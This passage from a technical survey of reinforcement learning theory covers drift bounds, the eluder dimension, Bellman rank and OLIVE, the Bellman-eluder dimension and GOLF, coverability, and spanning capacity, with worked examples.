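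Suppose the learner runs policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, one per episode, and ends with $\hat\pi$. At each step, the gap between a function's average over the recorded states and its expectation under $\hat\pi$ has two parts. One is sampling error around the average state distribution of the $n$ policies, and the other comes from the difference between that distribution and the state distribution of $\hat\pi$.

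Ordinary symmetrization handles the sampling error if the episodes are independent, even if their distributions differ, because each state can be swapped with a ghost state from the same policy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same fact for data that come in blocks from different distributions. For the drift, Qian and colleagues assume that the expected value of any function in the class changes by at most $L_\Pi$ times the total variation distance between two policies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions in the same state, so it is at most 1.

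With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the bound on the gap, summed over the steps, is

$$L_\Pi H\sqrt{2\log A}\;+\;2\sum_{h=1}^H\hat{\mathfrak R}_h\;+\;3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{\mathfrak R}_h$ is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the value functions on the states recorded at step $h$.

The first term, for drift, does not shrink with more episodes, and it is larger than a bound that needs no analysis of the training run. The distance between two policies never exceeds 1, so the drift at each step is at most $L_\Pi$, but the formula gives $1.18\,L_\Pi$ for two actions and $1.67\,L_\Pi$ for four. In the two-room game, $L_\Pi$ is 0.8 at the second step, so the formula gives a bound of 0.94, although the true maximum is 0.8.

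The looseness comes from how the proof measures the distance from $\hat\pi$ to each earlier policy. It goes back to the first policy, which is assumed to act uniformly at random, and then forward through every update. An earlier line of the proof contains only the average distance between $\hat\pi$ and the policies in the run. If the policy stopped changing after a tenth of the episodes, that average would be at most 0.1, and the drift would be at most $0.1\,L_\Pi$.

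The assumptions are also demanding. The KL divergence between successive policies must be at most $4\log A/n^2$. For two actions and 10,000 episodes, that is about $3\times10^{-8}$, which limits the change in any action's probability to about 0.0001 per episode. Doubling the number of episodes halves that probability limit. The assumption that episodes are independent fails if the learner uses earlier ones to choose $\pi_t$, as nearly every algorithm does. The martingale law would control the average sampling error without independence, but the bound would then depend on the larger sequential complexity instead of the ordinary one. The mixing-time bound of Zitouni and colleagues addresses a different dependence, between successive steps of trajectories from a given behaviour policy.

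Qian and colleagues also tested whether regularization, which should reduce the complexity term, narrows the gap. They trained a deep Q-network, a standard value-based learner, on two small grid tasks with five random seeds. On the taxi task, the strongest penalty on weight size reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1, but a penalty 10,000 times weaker reduced it to 16.2. The unregularized result also had a standard deviation of 22.9. Regularization seems to help, but the gap shows no clear trend with the strength of the penalty, so this is weak evidence that the Rademacher term is the reason.

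## Measures of exploration: eluder dimension, Bellman rank and coverability

A learner can fit all of its past data and still be wrong about a state it has never visited. Sequential Rademacher complexity does not limit how often this happens, because its guarantees cover only the policies that the learner ran. Theorists have therefore developed measures that count how often new data can contradict a hypothesis that fitted all the earlier data. The eluder dimension depends only on the function class, while Bellman rank and coverability also depend on the environment.

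### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, give an example with $n$ actions, one of which has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. The class contains one reward function for each action, and its VC dimension is 1 because no function assigns 1 to two actions. A constant prediction of 0 is wrong on a random action with probability only $1/n$, but to find the rewarded action the learner has to try the actions one by one, as in the tree with one rewarded leaf.

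To measure this difficulty, let $f^\star$ be the true function. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence of points $x_1,x_2,\dots$ for which the class contains functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ such that, for every $i$,

$$|f_i(x_i)-f^\star(x_i)|>\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^\star(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

Each $f_i$ fits all the earlier points and is wrong about the next one. The definition takes the worst case over every $f^\star$ in the class and every scale of at least $\varepsilon$. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses this version. It is never larger than Russo and Van Roy's original, which compares pairs of functions. The name refers to an imagined opponent who picks the points and tries to show the learner poorly understood actions for as long as possible. In the example, this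 opponent can show $n-1$ actions that give no reward, and each time the candidate for the next action fits everything seen so far, so the eluder dimension is $n-1$.

For linear functions $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ in $d$ dimensions, the eluder dimension is about $d$. If we require exact fits, it is at most $d$ because two linear functions that agree on some points also agree on every linear combination of those points. They can therefore differ at a new point only if it is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and a sequence can contain at most $d$ such points.

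Allowing an error of $\varepsilon$ adds a logarithm. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and weight vectors have length at most $R$. Let $w_i$ be the difference between the weight vectors of $f_i$ and $f^\star$, and let

$$V_i=\lambda I+\sum_{j<i}x_jx_j^\top,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4R^2}.$$

The two conditions in the definition imply $w_i^\top V_iw_i\le2\varepsilon^2$ and $\langle w_i,x_i\rangle^2>\varepsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $x_i^\top V_i^{-1}x_i$ is then greater than $\tfrac12$, so adding $x_ix_i^\top$ multiplies the determinant of $V_i$ by more than $\tfrac32$. But each point adds at most 1 to the trace, which keeps the determinant after $m$ points below $(\lambda+m/d)^d$. Combining the two gives

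$$\Big(\frac32\Big)^m\le\Big(1+\frac{4R^2m}{d\,\varepsilon^2}\Big)^d .$$

The left side grows much faster in $m$ than the right, so $m$ is at most of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With ten dimensions, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the inequality allows at most 224 points, regardless of the number of actions. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the logarithm is necessary.

### From surprises to lost reward

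To use the eluder dimension, the learner keeps a confidence set of all functions whose squared distance from the least-squares fit, summed over past actions, is at most $\beta$. For a finite class and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy's analysis gives $\beta=2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, and the set then contains the true reward function in every round with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The width of the set at an action is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards that its members predict there.

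An optimistic learner takes the action with the highest prediction of any function in the set. If the set contains the truth, this prediction is at least as high as the best true reward, so the learner loses at most the width at the action it took. Russo and Van Roy prove that the width at the chosen action exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most

$$\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)\times(\text{eluder dimension at scale }\varepsilon)$$

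rounds. For $2^{20}$ functions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 13,500 rounds per unit of eluder dimension.

The proof uses the pairwise definition, in which an action depends on a group of past actions if any two functions that nearly agree on the group also nearly agree on the action. Suppose that two functions in the set differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at the current action. Their total squared distance on every group the action depends on must then exceed $\varepsilon^2$. Since their total squared distance over the whole past is at most $4\beta$, the action depends on fewer than $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ disjoint groups. A sequence in which no action depends on its predecessors cannot be longer than the eluder dimension, so any long list of actions contains one that depends on many disjoint groups. The list of actions at which two functions in the set differ by more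 than $\varepsilon$ therefore cannot be long.

Over $T$ rounds the total loss is at most of order $\sqrt{\dim\cdot\log|\mathcal F|\cdot T}$, where $\dim$ is the eluder dimension at scale $1/T$. The factor $\log|\mathcal F|$ accounts for noise, as in supervised learning, and the eluder dimension accounts for exploration. The same bound holds for posterior sampling, in which the learner draws a function according to its probability given the data and takes the best action for that function. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, applied the eluder dimension to classes of environment models.

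### Which classes have a small eluder dimension

For yes/no functions, a finite VC dimension does not imply a finite eluder dimension. For example, thresholds on the points 1 to $n$ answer "yes" above a cut-off. If the true answer is "no" everywhere and an opponent shows the points in increasing order, a threshold just below the next point always fits the answers so far but is wrong about that point. The eluder dimension is therefore $n$, although a learner that chose its own points could find any cut-off in about $\log_2 n$ tests by binary search.

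Li and colleagues show that every long eluder sequence contains a long star or a long threshold pattern. In a star, each function differs from $f^\star$ at its own point and at none of the others. In a threshold pattern, each function differs from $f^\star$ at its own point and at all later ones. The star number is the length of the longest star, and it governs active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest threshold pattern, and it is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite.

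If the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension is $k$, the eluder dimension lies between $k$ and $4^k$. The proof of the upper bound uses a graph with one vertex for each member of an eluder sequence. For $i<j$, a red edge joins vertices $i$ and $j$ if $f_i$ agrees with $f^\star$ at $x_j$, and a blue edge joins them if it disagrees. Vertices joined only by red edges form a star, and vertices joined only by blue edges form a threshold pattern. By Ramsey's theorem, any such graph with $4^k$ vertices contains $k$ vertices joined only by edges of one colour.

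A finite eluder dimension is a stricter requirement than online learnability. Real-valued linear functions meet it, but linear classifiers do not. Li studies the binary version for policy classes under the name "policy eluder dimension".

Li and colleagues use parities to show that function classes far from linear can have small eluder dimensions, contrary to what some theorists had suspected. A parity multiplies together a hidden subset of $d$ plus and minus signs. The class of parities has eluder dimension at most $d$, because parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. But a linear representation over the real numbers, even one followed by a smooth increasing function, needs at least $2^{d/2}-1$ dimensions, or about a million for $d=40$.

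Neural networks are the more serious difficulty. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0. With a suitable threshold, it is positive only on a small cap of the sphere of inputs. In high dimensions the sphere has room for an enormous number of caps whose centres lie outside one another, and each cap has a unit that is 0 at all the other centres. This is a star pattern. Li and colleagues use it to show that the eluder dimension of a single unit in $d$ dimensions, with weights of length at most $R$, is at least

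$$\Big(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

For $d=20$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.025$, this is ten billion.

Part of this difficulty is real, because finding the one cap with a positive reward again means searching a vast number of places. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves that finding the best action takes exponentially many samples when the reward is a network with one hidden layer, so its algorithm aims only for a local maximum. In other cases the eluder dimension overstates the difficulty. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a class of single-unit functions that has an exponential eluder dimension but that a different algorithm learns more efficiently. An exponential eluder dimension means that the analysis of confidence sets gives no useful bound,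 but it does not prove that the problem is hard.

### Bellman rank

The eluder dimension takes the worst case over all points, including states that no policy can reach. A measure for reinforcement learning can use the fact that the environment may allow only a few kinds of state distribution. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, do this with a table of errors. Let $f$ be a candidate for $Q^\star$ with greedy policy $\pi_f$. Its average Bellman error at step $h$ under a policy $\pi$ is

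$$\mathcal B_h(f,\pi)=\mathbb E\big[f_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the actions before step $h$, and $\pi_f$ chooses $a_h$ and $a_{h+1}$. For each step, make a matrix with one row for each candidate $f$ and one column for each policy $\pi_{f'}$ of a candidate $f'$, and enter $\mathcal B_h(f,\pi_{f'})$. The Bellman rank $M$ is the largest rank of these matrices. Equivalently, every entry is an inner product of two vectors of length $M$, one of which depends only on the policy and the other only on the function tested.

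In the two-room game, a candidate's average error at step 2 is

$$\mathcal B_2(f,\pi)=P^\pi(A)\,e_f(A)+P^\pi(B)\,e_f(B),$$

where $e_f$ is the error of $f$ in each room. Suppose that one candidate overvalues its chosen action in room A by 0.5 and another overvalues its chosen action in room B by 0.25. Under a policy that starts with "left" their average errors are 0.5 and 0, and under one that starts with "right" they are 0.1 and 0.2. With a million candidates the matrix would have a million rows and columns, but its rank would still be at most 2.

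The rank also stays at 2 if the learner sees a camera image of the room instead of its name, however many images there are, because the room alone determines the distribution of images. More generally, Jiang and colleagues show that the Bellman rank is at most the number of states in a finite environment. It is at most the number of hidden states if the learner's value functions use only the current observation, and at most the rank of the transition matrix if all states are visible. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, each node at the last step has its own policies and candidates, so the rank is about half a million.

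### Eliminating candidates

The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues is called OLIVE. It repeats four steps:

1. Among the surviving candidates, choose the one that predicts the highest value from the start. Run its greedy policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the candidate's average Bellman error at each step. If the errors add up to little, return its policy and stop.
3. Otherwise pick a step $h$ with a large error. Collect new episodes with the same policy, but choose the action at step $h$ at random.
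4. Use these episodes to estimate the average Bellman error of every surviving candidate at step $h$, and discard those whose error is not close to 0.

$Q^\star$ has no Bellman error, so it is never eliminated, and the chosen candidate's prediction is therefore at least the optimal value. Any candidate's prediction exceeds the real value of its policy by exactly the sum of the candidate's average Bellman errors along that policy. If this sum is small for the chosen candidate, the returned policy is close to optimal.

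Low rank limits the number of rounds. Without sampling error, each round that tests step $h$ leaves only candidates whose vectors are orthogonal to the vector of the policy that gathered the data. The vector of a candidate chosen in a later such round is therefore orthogonal to all the earlier policy vectors. If the candidate has a nonzero error at step $h$ under its own policy, that policy's vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones. At most $M$ vectors in an $M$-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so there are at most $M$ rounds for each step and $MH$ in total. With sampling error, a volume argument replaces linear independence and adds a logarithmic factor.

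The number of episodes for a class of $N$ candidates is then at most of order

$$\frac{M^2H^3A}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac N\delta,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Each round takes about $H^2MA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and there are about $MH$ rounds. Within a round, one batch from a fixed policy tests all candidates at once, which is uniform convergence in its supervised form and explains the $\log N$. The estimate reweights only the single random action at step $h$, so it multiplies the cost by $A$ and not by $A^H$. The constants are large. With ten steps, two actions, a rank of 10, a million candidates and an accuracy of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the explicit formula gives about 24 billion episodes per round.

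OLIVE needs only realizability, not Bellman completeness. The squared temporal-difference loss is biased when next states are random, but OLIVE averages the errors without squaring them, which avoids the bias, so one next state per transition is enough. However, OLIVE has to go through all the surviving candidates in every round, which is impossible for a neural network. Jiang and colleagues describe this computational problem as its biggest weakness.

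### Witness rank, bilinear classes and the Bellman-eluder dimension

Several later measures extend the same idea. Witness rank, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits to Sun and colleagues, applies to model classes. Each entry of its matrix measures how badly one model's predicted transitions match the data that another model's policy gathers. Bilinear classes, from Du and colleagues, keep the inner product between a policy's vector and a hypothesis's vector but allow tests other than the average Bellman error.

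Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, combine Bellman rank with the eluder dimension. Distributions over states and actions take the place of points, and the Bellman errors of the candidates take the place of functions. Let $\delta_i=f_{i,h}-\mathcal T f_{i,h+1}$ be the Bellman error of candidate $f_i$ at step $h$, as a function of the state and action. The Bellman-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies $\pi_i$ and candidates $f_i$ with

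$$\big|\mathbb E^{\pi_i}[\delta_i]\big|>\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j<i}\big(\mathbb E^{\pi_j}[\delta_i]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2 ,$$

with the same rule about scales as before. Here $\pi_i$ also chooses the action at step $h$, and a variant lets the candidate choose it, as in Bellman rank. If the matrix of errors has rank $M$, its entries are inner products in $M$ dimensions, so the argument for linear functions bounds the sequence by about $M$ times a logarithm. The family of problems with a low Bellman-eluder dimension also includes those with a low eluder dimension, some of which have a large Bellman rank.

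For a class with Bellman-eluder dimension $d$ that satisfies Bellman completeness, Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi's algorithm GOLF needs on the order of $H^2d\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that OLIVE succeeds under slightly weaker assumptions but needs more episodes. The Bellman-eluder dimension is still used, for example in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), which studies learning from human feedback.

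### Coverability

Offline learning with completeness works well if the data have a small concentrability coefficient, which means that no policy visits any state-action pair much more often than the data do. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an online learner benefits if such a data distribution merely exists. The coverability of a policy class is the smallest concentrability that any distribution could achieve:

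$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} .$$

The learner does not know the best $\mu$ and has no samples from it. Xie and colleagues prove that the same number has a second form, which they call cumulative reachability:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}d^\pi_h(s,a).$$

Each term is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state-action pair. If a distribution $\mu$ has concentrability $C$, it gives each pair at least $1/C$ times this probability. Since the probabilities under $\mu$ add up to 1, $C$ cannot be smaller than the sum. A distribution proportional to the terms has concentrability equal to the sum.

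In the two-room game with two actions in each room, some policy reaches room A with certainty and another reaches room B with probability 0.8. The terms at step 2 are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to a coverability of 3.6. The coin-tossing logging policy had a concentrability of 4, and no data distribution can have one below 3.6. In the tree, no data set has a concentrability below about a million, so the coverability is about a million.

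Coverability is at most the number of states times the number of actions, and it is often much smaller. Xie and colleagues show that it does not increase if the learner sees rich observations, such as images, that reveal the underlying state, or if the state includes noise that the learner cannot influence, such as the traffic behind a robot. The result for noise is less obvious, because a policy can react to the noise and so correlate it with the part of the state that the policy controls.

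### Why average errors miss coverability

This kind of noise separates coverability from the earlier measures. Suppose a screen shows 1,000 random bits that stay fixed for an episode. At the start, the agent can go left for a certain reward of 0.5, or right to a room with a box that also gives 0.5. Candidate $f_i$ predicts that the box's reward will equal bit $i$, so its policy goes right only when bit $i$ is 1.

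Under the policy of $f_i$, half of the episodes reach the box, and $f_i$ overestimates the reward by 0.5 in each of those, for an average error of 0.25. Under the policy of another candidate $f_j$, bit $i$ is 1 in half of the episodes that reach the box, so the errors of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ cancel and the average error of $f_i$ is 0. OLIVE therefore cannot eliminate any of the 1,000 candidates until it runs that candidate's policy, and the Bellman-eluder dimension is at least 1,000. Coverability is at most 4, because the learner controls only which of two places it is in and which of two actions it takes there.

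Squared errors do not cancel. Every $f_i$ has an average squared error of 0.125 under any of these policies, so one batch from one policy is enough to detect the errors of all 1,000 candidates. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, for any $d$, there is a two-step environment with two actions, a complete class of $d$ functions and constant coverability, but a Bellman-eluder dimension of order $d$. OLIVE needs on the order of $d$ episodes there, while the loss of an algorithm that uses squared errors grows only with $\sqrt{\log d}$.

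### How GOLF explores

GOLF is such an algorithm. In each episode, it follows the greedy policy of the candidate with the highest predicted starting value, adds the new transitions to its data, and updates a confidence set. A candidate $f$ stays in the set if, at every step $h$,

$$\sum\big(f_h(s,a)-y\big)^2-\min_{g\in\mathcal F_h}\sum\big(g(s,a)-y\big)^2\le\beta,\qquad y=r+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

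where the sums run over all recorded transitions at that step. The subtraction removes the variance of the target, as in the minimax estimator for offline data. Completeness guarantees that $\mathcal F_h$ contains the best prediction of the target, so the class can act as its own helper class.

Xie and colleagues prove that, over $T$ episodes, GOLF's total loss compared with the optimal policy is, with high probability, at most of order

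$$H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T\,\log\frac{TH|\mathcal F|}{\delta}\,\log T}.$$

The policy from a randomly chosen episode is then within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about $H^2C_{\text{cov}}\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With $M$ hidden states, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most $MA$, so this bound is smaller than OLIVE's by a factor of about $MH$.

By optimism, as with OLIVE, the loss in each episode is at most the sum of the chosen candidate's average Bellman errors under its own policy. The confidence set, however, only ensures that the candidate's squared errors on earlier episodes add up to at most about $\beta$. The proof must therefore use the small errors on old data to bound the errors on new data, and it handles rarely visited pairs separately.

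Fix a step, and let $\mu^\star$ be the best covering distribution. Call a state-action pair new until the past policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^\star(s,a)$. No single policy visits the pair with probability above $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^\star(s,a)$, so the expected number of visits while the pair is new is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^\star(s,a)$. Summed over all pairs, this is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$, or 7.2 in the two-room game, however many episodes the learner runs. Errors are at most 1, so new pairs add at most this amount to the loss.

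For the remaining pairs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total error by the square root of a product. The first factor is the sum of the squared errors on past data, which is at most about $\beta T$ over all episodes. The second is the sum, over episodes and pairs, of the pair's current visiting probability squared, divided by its total past probability. For a pair that every policy visits with probability $p$, the terms are $p, \tfrac{p}{2}, \tfrac{p}{3}, \dots$, which add up to about $p\log T$. In general, each pair contributes at most its highest visiting probability times a multiple of $\log T$. By the second form of coverability, the sum over all pairs is then at most of order $C_{\text{cov}}\log T$.

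This step works only with squared errors, because a sum of squares over all states limits the error on any part of them. Replacing average errors with squared ones in the second condition of the Bellman-eluder dimension almost repairs that measure, but not completely. The modified dimension can be as large as $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$, because it counts an error just above the threshold the same as a much larger one. The resulting bound on the total loss grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, which is a factor of 10 after a million episodes. Xie and colleagues therefore define a sequential extrapolation coefficient, which adds up the sizes of the errors instead of counting them:

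$$\max\ \sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\big(\mathbb E^{\pi_t}[\delta_t]\big)^2}{\max\big\{1,\ \sum_{i<t}\mathbb E^{\pi_i}[\delta_t^2]\big\}},$$

where the maximum is over sequences of policies and Bellman errors. It is small whenever coverability or the Bellman-eluder dimension is small, and GOLF's guarantee holds with it in place of either.

Weaker forms of coverage that are useful offline do not help online. Every environment has a distribution that covers the optimal policy perfectly, namely the one that policy produces, so assuming that such a distribution exists does not make online learning easier. Xie and colleagues also consider distributions that cover only the Bellman errors of the candidates, on average over the steps. They construct environments where such a distribution exists and the class is complete, but any online learner needs a number of episodes exponential in the horizon or in the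 coverage coefficient, unless the number of states is small.

### Can anyone measure these quantities?

Bellman rank and coverability depend on the environment, which the learner does not know, but the algorithms can run without knowing either value. GOLF's parameter $\beta$ depends on the size of the class and the number of episodes but not on coverability, and OLIVE can start with a low guess of the rank and double it whenever the guess proves too small. However, the learner cannot tell in advance how many episodes will be enough. The worst case over environments depends only on the policy class, but it can be far larger than the value for the actual environment.

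Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, note that the eluder dimension would rate all commonly used environments as infinitely hard, because it is exponential even for shallow ReLU networks. Their benchmark library, Pharos, computes simpler measures for environments with up to millions of states, including the diameter, which is the expected number of steps needed to get between the two states farthest apart. Pharos can also present the same environment to a learner as a short list of numbers or as an image.

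Conserva and colleagues trained a deep Q-network and a table-based learner, and found that the simpler measures predict a deep learner's performance poorly. The form of the observations often mattered more than the difficulty of the underlying environment. They did not compute Bellman rank or coverability, so their results are only indirect evidence about those measures. But coverability does not increase when images replace the underlying states, so it could not explain the extra difficulty of learning from images either. In GOLF's bound, images could have an effect only through the size of the function class or a failure of completeness.

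### The online completeness question

OLIVE needs only realizability, but it can fail under coverability because positive and negative errors can cancel in the averages it uses. GOLF succeeds under coverability, but it estimates squared errors from single next states and therefore needs completeness. Nobody knows whether an online learner can do without both completeness and a low Bellman rank. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* states the problem as whether a learner, given a value-function class that contains $Q^\star$, can find a near-optimal policy with a number of episodes polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$, $\log|\mathcal Q|$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

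The answer to the corresponding offline question is no, but the proof does not extend to the online setting. In its construction with planted states, an online learner can try both first actions and compare the rewards.

In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) show that realizability and coverability are enough for learners with local resets, which can return to any state they have already visited. Their algorithm, SimGolf, keeps GOLF's optimism but uses the resets to draw several next states from the same state and action. It can then estimate the squared Bellman error directly, as offline learners can with two next states per transition. They conjecture that the two conditions are not enough without resets. They also mention a positive result for ordinary online access, but it requires a second function class that represents the ratios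 between different policies' occupancy measures.

As in the offline case, a proof of the conjecture needs a vast family of environments that share far fewer value functions. A learner that uses the family as its model class can learn in a number of episodes polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $\log|\mathcal M|$, so the family must contain about $2^{2^H}$ environments to force exponentially many episodes in the horizon. These environments may have only about $2^H$ different functions $Q^\star$, or $\log|\mathcal Q|$ would be exponential too. They also need at least about $2^H$ different optimal policies, or the learner could try them one by one. For a horizon of 20, it would take about a million bits to describe an environment but only 20 to describe its optimal value function. The family must also become easy to learn once the learner has local resets. I know of no construction in reinforcement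 learning with these sizes. The closest known examples have few policies but an enormous number of value functions, so they leave the question about value-function classes open.

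## Policy classes without assumptions on the environment: spanning capacity

Unlike Bellman rank and coverability, which depend on the environment, the VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, and its guarantees hold for every data distribution. Jia and colleagues looked for an equally general theory of reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a policy class $\Pi$ and knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards. They propose a measure of the policy class called the spanning capacity, which determines how many samples a learner with a simulator needs, up to a factor of the horizon and the logarithm of the class size. A learner that can only run episodes may need far more samples than this.

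### Counting what a class can reach

In a deterministic environment every action has one fixed outcome, so a deterministic policy follows a single path and visits one state-action pair at each step. Count the pairs at step $h$ that at least one policy in $\Pi$ visits. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all deterministic environments $M$ with the given states, actions and horizon:

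$$\mathfrak C(\Pi)=\max_{h}\ \max_{M}\ \big|\{(s,a):\ \text{some }\pi\in\Pi\text{ visits }(s,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ in }M\}\big| .$$

Because the formula takes the maximum over environments, the result depends only on the policy class.

The capacity is at most the smallest of the number of action sequences $A^H$, the number of policies $|\Pi|$, and the number of state-action pairs $SA$, the same three quantities as in the no-free-lunch bound. In a contextual bandit, which has one step, the capacity is at most $A$. For the class of all policies, it can reach the smaller of $A^H$ and $SA$.

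Many classes have a much smaller capacity. In the singleton class, for example, each policy takes action 1 in one chosen state and action 0 everywhere else. Such a policy can leave the path of the policy that always takes action 0 at only one of the $H$ steps, and after that it always takes action 0. The class therefore reaches at most $H+1$ state-action pairs at the last step. With 20 steps the capacity is 21, while the smallest of the three limits can be $2^{20}$.

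The table compares several classes with two actions, 20 steps and $2^{20}$ states at each step.

| Policy class | Number of policies | VC dimension | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons: action 1 in one chosen state | 21 million | 1 | 21 |
| Two-tons: action 1 in at most two chosen states | 220 trillion | 2 | 211 |
| One-active: free choice in 20 fixed states, one per step, and action 0 elsewhere | 1 million | 20 | 21 |
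| All-active: as above, with a million different sets of 20 states to choose from | 1 trillion | 20 | 211 |
| Thresholds: action 1 in states numbered at or above a cut-off | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| All policies | $2^{21\text{ million}}$ | 21 million | 1 million |

The spanning capacity of the two-tons is the number of action sequences of length 20 with at most two 1s, which is $1+20+190=211$. The one-active class has a million policies, but at each step they differ in only one state, so the number of reachable state-action pairs grows by at most one per step.

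Thresholds are one of the simplest classes in supervised learning, but their spanning capacity is as large as that of the class of all policies. To see this, consider an environment that runs a binary search for the policy's cut-off. The first state is the middle number, and each action leads to the middle of the range that could still contain the cut-off. After 20 steps, about a million cut-offs have each led to a different state-action pair. The same halving tree makes thresholds unlearnable online.

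Jia and colleagues prove a general version for classes whose policies act the same way at every step. The spanning capacity is at least about the smaller of $2^H$ and the threshold dimension, and at least the smaller of $H+1$ and the star number. It is at most 2 to the power of the policy eluder dimension. They suspect that this upper bound is very loose, since they know of no class for which it improves on the three simple upper bounds.

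Linear policies contain arbitrarily long threshold patterns even in two dimensions, so their capacity is $2^H$. The same holds for any neural network that can represent thresholds on a continuous input. For such classes, no learner can do well in every environment without exponentially many samples. The capacity can also change with the state space. Replacing each of the 20 free states in the one-active class with a continuous range of states, where the policies can act differently at every point, raises the capacity from 21 to $2^{20}$.

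### The worst case of coverability

In a deterministic environment, a policy reaches a state-action pair with probability 0 or 1, so coverability, the sum of the highest probabilities of reaching each pair, is the number of pairs that the class can reach. The spanning capacity is therefore the largest coverability in any deterministic environment. Jia and colleagues prove that random environments cannot exceed it:

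$$\max_{M\ \text{random or deterministic}}C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi,M)=\mathfrak C(\Pi).$$

The proof first fixes the outcomes of the random transitions and allows a different policy for each pair under each set of outcomes, which can only increase the sum. The resulting sum is an average, over outcomes, of the number of pairs that the class can reach. This average is at most its largest term, which is the number of pairs that the class can reach in some deterministic environment.

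The two-room game has a coverability of 3.6. The action "right" leads to room B with probability 0.8, in which case the policies can reach both rooms and thus four state-action pairs. Otherwise it leads to room A, and they can reach only the two pairs there. The average is $0.8\cdot4+0.2\cdot2=3.6$. If "right" always led to room B, the coverability would be 4, which is the spanning capacity of the class of all policies in this game.

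### Bounds for a learner with a simulator

With a generative model, the number of samples $n$ that a learner needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

$$\Omega\Big(\frac{\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \le\ n\ \le\ O\Big(\frac{H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}\Big).$$

The upper bound uses the trajectory trees of Kearns and colleagues, but the learner samples only the state-action pairs that some policy in the class can reach, instead of every action at every node. The sampled outcomes form a deterministic environment, so each step contributes at most $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ pairs, and a tree takes at most $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ calls. The learner can still compute every policy's score on every tree, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the class apply as before.

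For the 21 million singleton policies in the table, estimating every value to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 1,028 trees. A pruned tree needs at most $2+3+\dots+21=230$ calls, so all the trees together need at most about 236,000, compared with 2.2 billion for full trees.

The lower bound uses the deterministic environment and the step at which the class reaches the most state-action pairs. Each of these pairs gives a random reward, with one pair slightly better on average than the others, and every other reward is 0. A policy's value is then the average reward of the one pair it visits at that step. Each call to the simulator gives information about only one pair, so even a learner that knows all the transitions faces a bandit problem with $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ arms. This argument works for every policy class, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem concerns only the worst one.

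The two bounds differ by a factor of about $H\log|\Pi|$, and at least part of the logarithm is necessary. Binary classification is a one-step problem with two actions, so every policy class has spanning capacity at most 2, but the number of examples needed still grows with the VC dimension. The capacity measures how much the learner has to explore, and $\log|\Pi|$ accounts for the number of policies it has to compare on the same data.

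Unlike the VC dimension, which can be infinite, the spanning capacity is at most $A^H$, so it is finite for every class with finitely many actions. It therefore separates classes by whether the sample size grows polynomially or exponentially with the horizon, not by whether they are learnable in the strict sense.

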